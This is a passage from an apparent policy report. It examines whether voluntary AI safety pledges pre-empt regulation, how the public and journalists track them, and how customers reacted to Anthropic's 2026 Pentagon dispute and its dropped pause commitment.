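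Experiments like these also give every participant the information. Outside them, as the recognition figures showed, about half of American voters do not know Anthropic's name, and far fewer can know what it has promised. So even if pledges strongly reassure the people who hear about them, their direct effect on national opinion is probably small now. Public ignorance limits the harm that this view predicts, but if promises hold only when the public watches, the same ignorance keeps them from holding. Legislators and activists are much more likely to have heard of the pledges, so any pre-emption so far probably happened through them.

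### When a pledge does more harm than good

Even a pledge that makes a law less likely could still be worth having, because it may give some protection if no law passes. Call the chance of a law *L* if there is a pledge, the chance that companies keep the pledge *k*, and the protection a kept pledge gives, as a share of what the law would give, *g*. The protection to expect is then

*L* + (1 − *L*) × *k* × *g*

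Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing if the companies promise nothing, and a 20% chance if they make a pledge. A kept pledge gives half as much protection as the law. If the companies have a 50% chance of keeping it, the expected protection is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is better than the 0.30 without a pledge. If the chance is only 20%, the expected protection is 0.28, which is worse than having no pledge. The pledge breaks even when the companies have a 25% chance of keeping it.

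That threshold rises quickly as the pre-emption effect grows. If the pledge lowers the chance of a law from 30% to 10%, it does net good only if the companies are more than 44% likely to keep it. The survey experiments do not measure how much a pledge lowers the chance of a law, because public support can fall by ten points without changing any legislator's vote.

The result of this calculation depends on the promise. A company loses little by publishing a report on time, so it will probably do so. Pause commitments are expensive to keep, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped theirs. A pause pledge that prevented a law requiring companies to hold back unsafe models would therefore be a bad trade, even if it seemed stronger than a promise to publish reports.

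### Whether anyone is reassured

The public already seemed fairly sceptical in 2023. Ipsos polled Americans on the White House commitments the month after the announcement, and most supported them (Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*). But many said they did not trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and doubted that the federal government could regulate it. Most wanted the commitments to be more than voluntary.

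The last finding counts against a simple version of pre-emption, since people could like a promise and still want a law. But the respondents also thought that the commitments made a good future with AI more likely, so the promises may have reassured them a little. Ipsos did not compare them with people who had heard nothing about the commitments, so there is no way to know whether demand for a law would have been stronger without the promises. The public was already very worried about AI when the commitments were announced. In a poll of 1,001 people that ended that day, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)).

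More recent surveys find a lot of suspicion about the companies' motives. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% of adults thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The other 33% were not sure or said they did not have enough information. Among people who gave a view, about 64% chose the companies' benefit. The question was about proposed regulations, though, and someone could distrust OpenAI's lobbying but still believe its promise to test its models.

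Morning Consult gave 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies in May 2026. Laughlin reports that only 13% agreed that the companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. The other 87% do not necessarily think the companies are insincere, since no positive statement got more than 31%, even the one about making information easier to access. Another 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, so at least 54% endorsed neither that statement nor the one about sincerity. Many of them probably have no firm opinion, and they are the people a pledge could most easily reassure.

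A YouGov survey of almost 52,000 Americans, commissioned by Anthropic (2026) and conducted in late 2025, also found little trust. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the federal government did worse than AI companies. The order may differ because deciding how everyone develops AI is a different job from using it well. In both surveys, however, people who distrust the companies often also distrust the federal government, which would have to replace the companies' promises with law.

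Americans still prefer mandatory rules to voluntary ones when pollsters offer them a direct choice. In a June 2026 survey, voters favoured required over voluntary review of the most capable models before release by nearly three to one, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The institute campaigns for stronger AI rules and chose the survey questions.

The preference for government over company control looks much weaker when people have to weigh it against other features of a policy. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first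 raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while putting the government in charge raised it by only about a quarter as much.

The result also differed between countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, people in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less equipped to govern complex technologies. If so, pledges might reassure people most in the countries least able to check whether companies keep them.

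Distrust of AI companies may protect people from pre-emption less than it seems to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI, so a pledge that made people trust the companies more would not necessarily make them want fewer rules. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention, which fits what Brodeur and colleagues found with their positive messages. A pledge could weaken the demand for law even among people who distrust AI companies, if it persuaded them that AI had become less dangerous.

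Company promises seem less likely to satisfy people who already care about oversight than people who were not pressing hard for it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI. For each extra point respondents gave the importance of monitoring on a ten-point scale, their odds of choosing private firms rather than "none of the above" fell by about 9%.

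### The trouble with distrusting everyone

If people assume that every AI company is lying, a company that keeps an expensive promise gets the same reputation as one that breaks it, but spends more. Distrust would then protect people from false reassurance but remove one of the few rewards for honesty.

Americans seem to distrust the AI industry as a group but still distinguish between its members, based on Morning Consult's figures. Six in ten of the AI brands it tracks are in the most distrusted quarter of more than 3,000 brands of all kinds. Yet among people with an opinion, the share who trust a brand varies a good deal from one AI brand to another. The table gives Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, that share calculated from them, and the change since April 2025 in net trust (the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it).

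| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Share of those with an opinion who trust it | Change in net trust over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 72% | +6.0 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 70% | −0.6 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 65% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 58% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 56% | −5.0 |

These scores do not seem to reflect whether companies keep their promises. Gemini gained the most, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind among the developers that had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Anthropic's score barely moved in a year when the company withdrew its own pause commitment and defied the Pentagon over two other commitments. Most adults have no opinion of Anthropic and probably noticed neither event, though the effects of the two may have cancelled out. The ranking seems more likely to reflect how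 familiar people are with the products and their parent companies.

A distrusted company can still improve its reputation by keeping promises that a dishonest company would break. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a company is sincere, and that sincere companies always keep their promises. If insincere companies keep an easy promise 80% of the time, seeing the company keep it should raise the estimate only to about 12%. If insincere companies keep a difficult promise just 20% of the time, seeing the company keep it should raise the estimate to about 36%. The promises that can overcome distrust are therefore the difficult ones, such as the commitment to pause. But people can revise their opinions this way only if they know which company made the promise and whether the company kept it.

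### Promises as first drafts

Supporters of voluntary commitments reply that promises can prepare the way for a law. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) points out that the documents accompanying the White House's announcement of the 2023 commitments called them "an important first step". Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023) described them as a first step towards bipartisan legislation. A company that has worked out how to test its models and report the results has shown legislators what they can reasonably demand, and some later laws did require practices that companies had first adopted voluntarily.

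In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that governments and companies can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than new laws. This is true, and useful when the technology changes every few months. But a company can also weaken a commitment as quickly as it can improve one, without needing anybody's vote.

There is also theoretical support for promises that are enforced. Han and Lenaerts (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a short race between AI developers who could either act independently or make binding agreements to act safely. The agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered, without the risk that heavy regulation would stifle a poorly understood technology. In the model, other developers or an institution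 punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Most real commitments have no such penalty, and if a government created one, the promise would become something close to a law.

Anthropic's behaviour gives the reply some support. The company now proposes mandatory independent safety testing for frontier models, with government authority to block or recall dangerous ones. A company that made promises only to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for this. However, West's remarks about OpenAI suggest that much depends on which models the rules would cover.

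Whether a promise leads to a law or replaces it may depend on what the government says when the companies sign. In 2023 the Biden administration presented the companies' commitments as a first step. Three years later, President Trump's message about the new Accord was that AI firms should police themselves. A voter who believed him would have less reason to ask for a law than one who had heard the promises described as a first step, even if the promises were identical.

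## Whether journalists and watchdog groups get the information to the public

The public usually learns from journalists that an AI company has broken a promise, and journalists often learn it from watchdog groups, independent bodies that compare what companies do with what they promised. Information can get lost at both steps. Watchdog groups can easily tell whether a company has published a document it promised, but they mostly have to take its word for what it does in private. Journalists then have to decide whether a finding is news, and they have much livelier stories to choose from than a revised policy document.

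### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House promises is the most detailed check on any set of voluntary commitments. They wrote 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that signed. The promise to report publicly on models, for example, became seven questions, including whether the company reports its model's limitations and the uses the model is unsuitable for. A company got a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described.

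Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and gave the same answer to 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for people using their own scoring rules, and the team blames much of it on the vague wording of the commitments. Wang and colleagues also decided to reward useful steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

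The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before evidence collection ended, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but that can't be right, because no company scored above two-thirds and so the average could not exceed 21%. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them make no models that produce either and received full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

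One of the 30 phrases is a promise to support initiatives that help citizens understand what AI is, what it can do and how it affects them. None of the 16 companies received the point for this promise.

These scores measure what companies have shown in public, which may differ a good deal from what they have done. A company with excellent weight security scores zero on it if it keeps its protections secret, and it may have a good reason to, since a detailed description would help a thief. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and ignored leaks and press reports. Journalists could therefore easily make the mistake of reporting that AI companies had kept 53% of their promises.

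### A report card for the industry

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than promises. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, using absolute standards and weighting the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged their letter grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

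The table compares the results with those of earlier editions and of Wang and colleagues. The figures for July 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's page for that edition.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
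| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

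The July 2026 reviewers criticised four developers for retreating from their pause pledges. Those four are the top four in the table, and all of them had a higher overall score than a year earlier. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 over a period in which it withdrew its most demanding promise. The Institute changed some of the indicators and reviewers between editions, so small differences mean little, and the companies earned credit for other things, such as fuller safety frameworks. But a reader who saw only the grades would not learn that the companies had retreated on anything. That information is in the written findings, where the first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse its retreat.

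Letter grades can also make a small difference look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026 with a score of 2.28, although 2.30 would have kept it at a C+.

The Institute is fairly frank about the limits of its assessment. It can't verify individual claims and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose so little about it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business readers, sensibly warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

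Poor grades also help the Future of Life Institute's own cause, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, since those customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about some indicators, but it explains less convincingly why Mistral got an F in five of the six areas, including governance, which has more to do with how a company runs itself.

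According to a summary of the July edition, the Future of Life Institute (2026) wants the grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark told Axios that the Institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half the companies now answer it, when hardly any were interested at first. The long-term change may be real, but five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026, out of a longer list, and xAI stopped answering.

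### Checks on a single promise

Some watchdog groups check one kind of promise at a time. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, including one to be transparent with the public. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes three chances the companies then had to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates for September, and the Brennan Center asked them in December.

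Warner got some information from 23 of them (85%). Only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three rounds, the companies that reported covered an average of 66% of the commitments, and many of their answers lacked detail. X, for example, assured the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what they did about it. The Brennan Center did not check whether any of the answers were true, and the accord gave no outsider the right to audit them.

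A senator got replies from nearly twice as many companies as a watchdog group did. By December the election was over, and some companies may have been tired of the subject. But a senator can also hold hearings and write laws, while a watchdog group can only report that a company didn't reply, which hurts the company only if people read the report.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checks whether AI companies keep promises that can be verified online. One of its trackers records whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety frameworks they promised, and another monitors changes to companies' safety policies. When xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final framework, the group noticed and the technology press reported it. These trackers let people keep up with changes without having to check for them themselves, but people still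 have to know that the trackers exist.

In a similar case, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without reporting its safety tests. It published a short document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. The company called the March release experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The lapse took five months to become a political complaint, even though anyone could have seen online that the safety report was missing.

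Journalists and watchdog groups have caught companies failing to publish documents on time and changing them. They have found out very little about what happens inside a company, such as a skipped test or a weakened safeguard, unless the company or an employee disclosed it.

### What journalists do with it

Journalists sometimes check for themselves whether companies have kept their commitments. A year after the White House commitments, according to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found more progress on testing models and watermarking their output than on sharing and publishing information. This was a serious follow-up, but it appeared in a magazine that most people don't read.

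Most AI news is about subjects other than policy and companies' safety commitments. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study of British coverage, *An Industry-Led Debate?*, found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the people quoted came from industry, about twice the share from universities. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund later examined 5,846 articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch, which came four years after the Reuters study. They found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the second half of the period, and that the coverage centred more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger. Journalists may therefore be more willing now to report bad news about AI. But if they find their stories by following political leaders, they will tend to miss a company's change to a safety commitment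 until a politician complains about it.

Some of the money for AI reporting comes from people with a stake in the subject. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, among others. Watchdogs and journalists are therefore less independent of each other than a reader might suppose. This doesn't show that the reporting is slanted, and AI companies spend far more on promoting their own message.

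The Index gets news coverage. The Institute's page for July 2025 lists articles by Reuters, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times*, among others, so the grades have reached outlets with large general audiences. What those audiences learned depends on what each journalist took from a long report. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, put the low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the headline. The Independent reported that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks, and it identified OpenAI as the creator of ChatGPT, a name many more readers would know. In July 2026, Axios led with the companies' retreat from their pledges, and eWEEK led with the fact that no company had scored above a C+. A person could read several of these articles and learn which company ranked highest without learning that any of them had made safety commitments.

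A scorecard may still be useful even if the public doesn't read it. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's study of an older index, by Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. Kogen read the group's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 campaign groups. Kogen concluded that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. Where the grades reached the public, they seem to have done so through campaigners who wanted evidence to support their case.

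Ordinary readers also come across less of the kind of news that watchdog groups need. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 54% of Americans said they had got news from social media and video sites in the past week, more than from television (50%) or from news sites and apps (48%). A clip of a politician attacking a company attracts more attention on social media and video sites than the version history of a safety policy.

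### Two stories from one week in February

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and in the same week it was refusing to lift its two limits on military use. Because the company and its reputation were the same in both cases, comparing news coverage of the two is a good test of which promises get reported.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles or internet searches about each story, so we have to compare them using cruder signs. At least two pollsters asked Americans about the Pentagon dispute, Morning Consult on 25 February and Change Research in early March. No published poll seems to have asked whether people had heard that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Morning Consult had probably written its questions before the new policy appeared, but pollsters who ran surveys in the following months could have asked about it.

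Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, written for people who follow the subject, puts the dispute first, with the subtitle "Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security". The newsletter discusses the loosening of safety commitments in the text, where it warns that each company's retreat speeds up development and so encourages the next, but a reader skimming the headline would miss this.

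The press covered the change of policy. The AI Now Institute republished one news report that called the amended commitment a "core safety principle". In that report Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Khlaaf had disliked the old policy too, arguing that it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. Because Khlaaf criticized the change but did not much want the old promise back, a reader could easily come away unsure whether losing it mattered.

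The Pentagon story is much easier to tell. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) summarises it in two sentences: Anthropic objects to its AI killing people without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth retaliates. The summary mentions only one of the two limits, but it has a hero and a villain, though readers may disagree about which is which, and they can follow it without knowing what a frontier safety policy is. An equally short account of the other story would have to explain that Anthropic had once promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and now promised to stop only in some circumstances.

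A dispute also keeps producing news. The Pentagon threatened, Anthropic refused, and the government acted, and each step gave reporters another article to write and inattentive readers another chance to notice, whereas Anthropic published its new policy only once. Both sides in the dispute also wanted an audience. Anthropic had good reason to publicise a promise it was keeping despite some harm to itself. It openly explained the promise it was withdrawing, but had no reason to keep drawing attention to it. News coverage of corporate climate targets followed a similar pattern. Firms that announced a success were far more likely to be covered than firms that failed.

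An editor with room for only one of these stories would still have been right to choose the dispute. A government trying to force a company to drop limits on surveillance and weapons is a bigger story than a revised policy by almost any standard. The dispute may even have drawn attention to the policy change, since people who had just learned Anthropic's name from it were more likely to notice other news about the company. But they may equally have concluded that Anthropic was the company that kept its promises.

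Few people had heard a lot even about the dispute when Morning Consult asked, so the quieter story very probably reached fewer.

The change had still not become common knowledge by September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. The resignation, with a named person and an accusation, made headlines around the world. In its reply, Anthropic pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That is accurate, because Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. But readers who relied on the description would probably think that the old promise stood, seven months after Anthropic had withdrawn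 it.

### The statement of November 2026

Critics of the February change got a much better opportunity in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, they published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The one-paragraph statement declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning of the dangers, of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

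The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the effort. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the group as joining a rare coalition. In the Center's more straightforward newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that the Center led the effort.

The coalition is unusual. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Few of them have inside knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards, and some have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

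Outsiders have more reason to take a statement seriously when people who normally disagree endorse it than when one faction does. But the signatories may have agreed to different things. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and someone who dislikes regulation can read that as a complaint about too much of it. Constantin reports that the Center's own announcement accuses Anthropic of lobbying to *weaken* AI safety bills. A reader who relied on the list of names would learn that many clever people distrust Anthropic, but little about what they want it to do.

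"Quietly" is unfair, at least as a description of what the company did, because Anthropic announced the new policy, gave its reasons and published the text, though few people heard about it. The statement also doesn't identify the pledges. To learn what they were, a reader needs the Center's announcement, which names the Responsible Scaling Policy and the dropped commitment to pause, or an article that repeats this, such as Constantin's.

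The statement put the February change back in the news nine months later by adding famous opponents and a scheduled event, both of which the story had lacked. In the Emirati newspaper *The National*, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) put the critics' charge that Anthropic had retreated on its promises directly under the headline. The Swiss news site Watson covered the statement in German for general readers. Three days later, US public radio reported critics' view that going public would test the company's commitment to safety, in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026).

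Anthropic answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had sought to create a race to the top on safety and remained "true to our vision". This responds to the charge that Anthropic has abandoned its values, but not to the more specific charge that it withdrew a promise, which is the one an outsider could check.

There are few signs that any of this reached people who were not already interested. Anyone with an email address could sign the statement online. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, 2026), and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 five days later, which is many for an open letter from experts but very few for a popular petition. Investors had at least as much reason as anyone to read the news about Anthropic that week, and they were not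 put off on the first day. The shares closed 17% above the offer price (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). The statement is only a few weeks old, and no pollster seems to have published a question about it yet.

More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the shares began trading. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Such a ban would go well beyond anything Anthropic has ever promised, and a person can want one without knowing that the company once had a policy of pausing.

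## Whether customers reward or punish companies over their promises

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether customers act on AI companies' promises. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic kept two commitments that the US military had ordered it to give up, and OpenAI took over the work Anthropic lost. By the weekend, Claude was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States, and people were sharing instructions for deleting ChatGPT. Some customers reacted, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how many did, for how long, or why.

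### From the ultimatum to the appeal

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that the company's contracts with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had never included mass domestic surveillance or weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine these records into a picture of anybody's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to run them.

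In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

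On the same day, the Pentagon's spokesman said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If he meant it, the two sides largely agreed on what the military should do with Claude and were fighting over whether a supplier could set the rules.

President Trump responded on 27 February by calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordering every federal agency to phase out its products within six months. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon contract, though he had earlier supported Anthropic's stand. This order of events comes from *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).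 The formal designation followed on 3 March, and an order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days came on 6 March.

OpenAI said it had secured the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", and stops the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI argued that its other protections made up for this. It would run the models in its own cloud instead of installing them on military devices, operate its own screening programs, and keep its own engineers with security clearances involved. It also said the contract held the government to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed, even if those later changed.

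The original surveillance clause did not mention the purchase of personal data, the legal gap that Amodei had complained about. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The amendment's use of "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leaves room to argue about information that the military gathers on Americans while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

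Anthropic went to court in March over two designations that Hegseth had made under different laws, and the two cases have had opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge said that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

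On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic and that the rest would follow within weeks.

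### How many people left ChatGPT

The most quoted figure about the consumer response comes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's number. The share of users ChatGPT lost could still be small, because it depends on how many people delete the app on an ordinary day.

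The table shows what the same 295% rise would mean for an app with 50 million American users. The user count and the ordinary deletion rates are invented.

| Users who delete the app on an ordinary day | Deletions on an ordinary day | Deletions after a 295% rise | Extra users lost that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 19,750 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 197,500 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 987,500 | 1.5% |

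The same headline would fit all three rows. OpenAI would have trouble noticing the loss in its accounts in the first row, but in the last it would lose a tenth of its American app users after a week of such days.

IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) made the 295% figure harder to interpret by comparing it with the app's "average daily churn of 9 per cent". Churn normally means the share of customers who leave, and an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose 94% of them in a month unless others replaced them. The 9% is much more likely to be the usual day-to-day change in the number of uninstalls.

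People can also delete the ChatGPT app without leaving OpenAI. They can keep using ChatGPT in a browser, reinstall the app the next week, or forget that deleting it does not cancel their subscription. Many of those who deleted it may never have paid OpenAI anything.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose even faster, by 775% on the Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. This figure has the same problem, and leaving a review requires even less of the reviewer than deleting an app does.

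The operator of the Instagram account for the boycott campaign, QuitGPT, said the account had gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The business blog Mean CEO's *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* credits the campaign with leading 1.5 million users to switch, but does not explain who counted them or how. Even if that number is right, it equals only 0.6% of the 250.5 million people who, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*, used ChatGPT on their phones every day.

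### How many people took up Claude

The download figures are more informative, because they cover both companies over several days. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* gives estimates first published by TechCrunch. American downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday to about Thursday's level. They fell again on Sunday.

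OpenAI didn't announce its contract until the end of the Friday, so most people who downloaded Claude that day can't have been reacting to it. They were presumably responding to Anthropic's refusal or to the government's attack on the company. By Saturday people could also have been punishing OpenAI, and the numbers don't separate that motive from a wish to reward Anthropic.

Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on the Saturday. The ranking reflects new downloads, not the number of users, so it favors a challenger: many people already had ChatGPT on their phones, and far fewer had Claude. On Google's app store, Claude was still fifth that Monday and ChatGPT was second.

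Claude was also rising before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd in Apple's store until Anthropic ran advertisements around the Super Bowl in early February that mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. It then rose into the top ten and stayed there. Claude gained more places after the advertisements than after the dispute, but moving from tenth to first may take many more downloads than moving from 42nd to tenth. The dispute probably caused most of the two-day doubling in downloads, since an advertising campaign nearly three weeks old is unlikely to have such a sudden effect.

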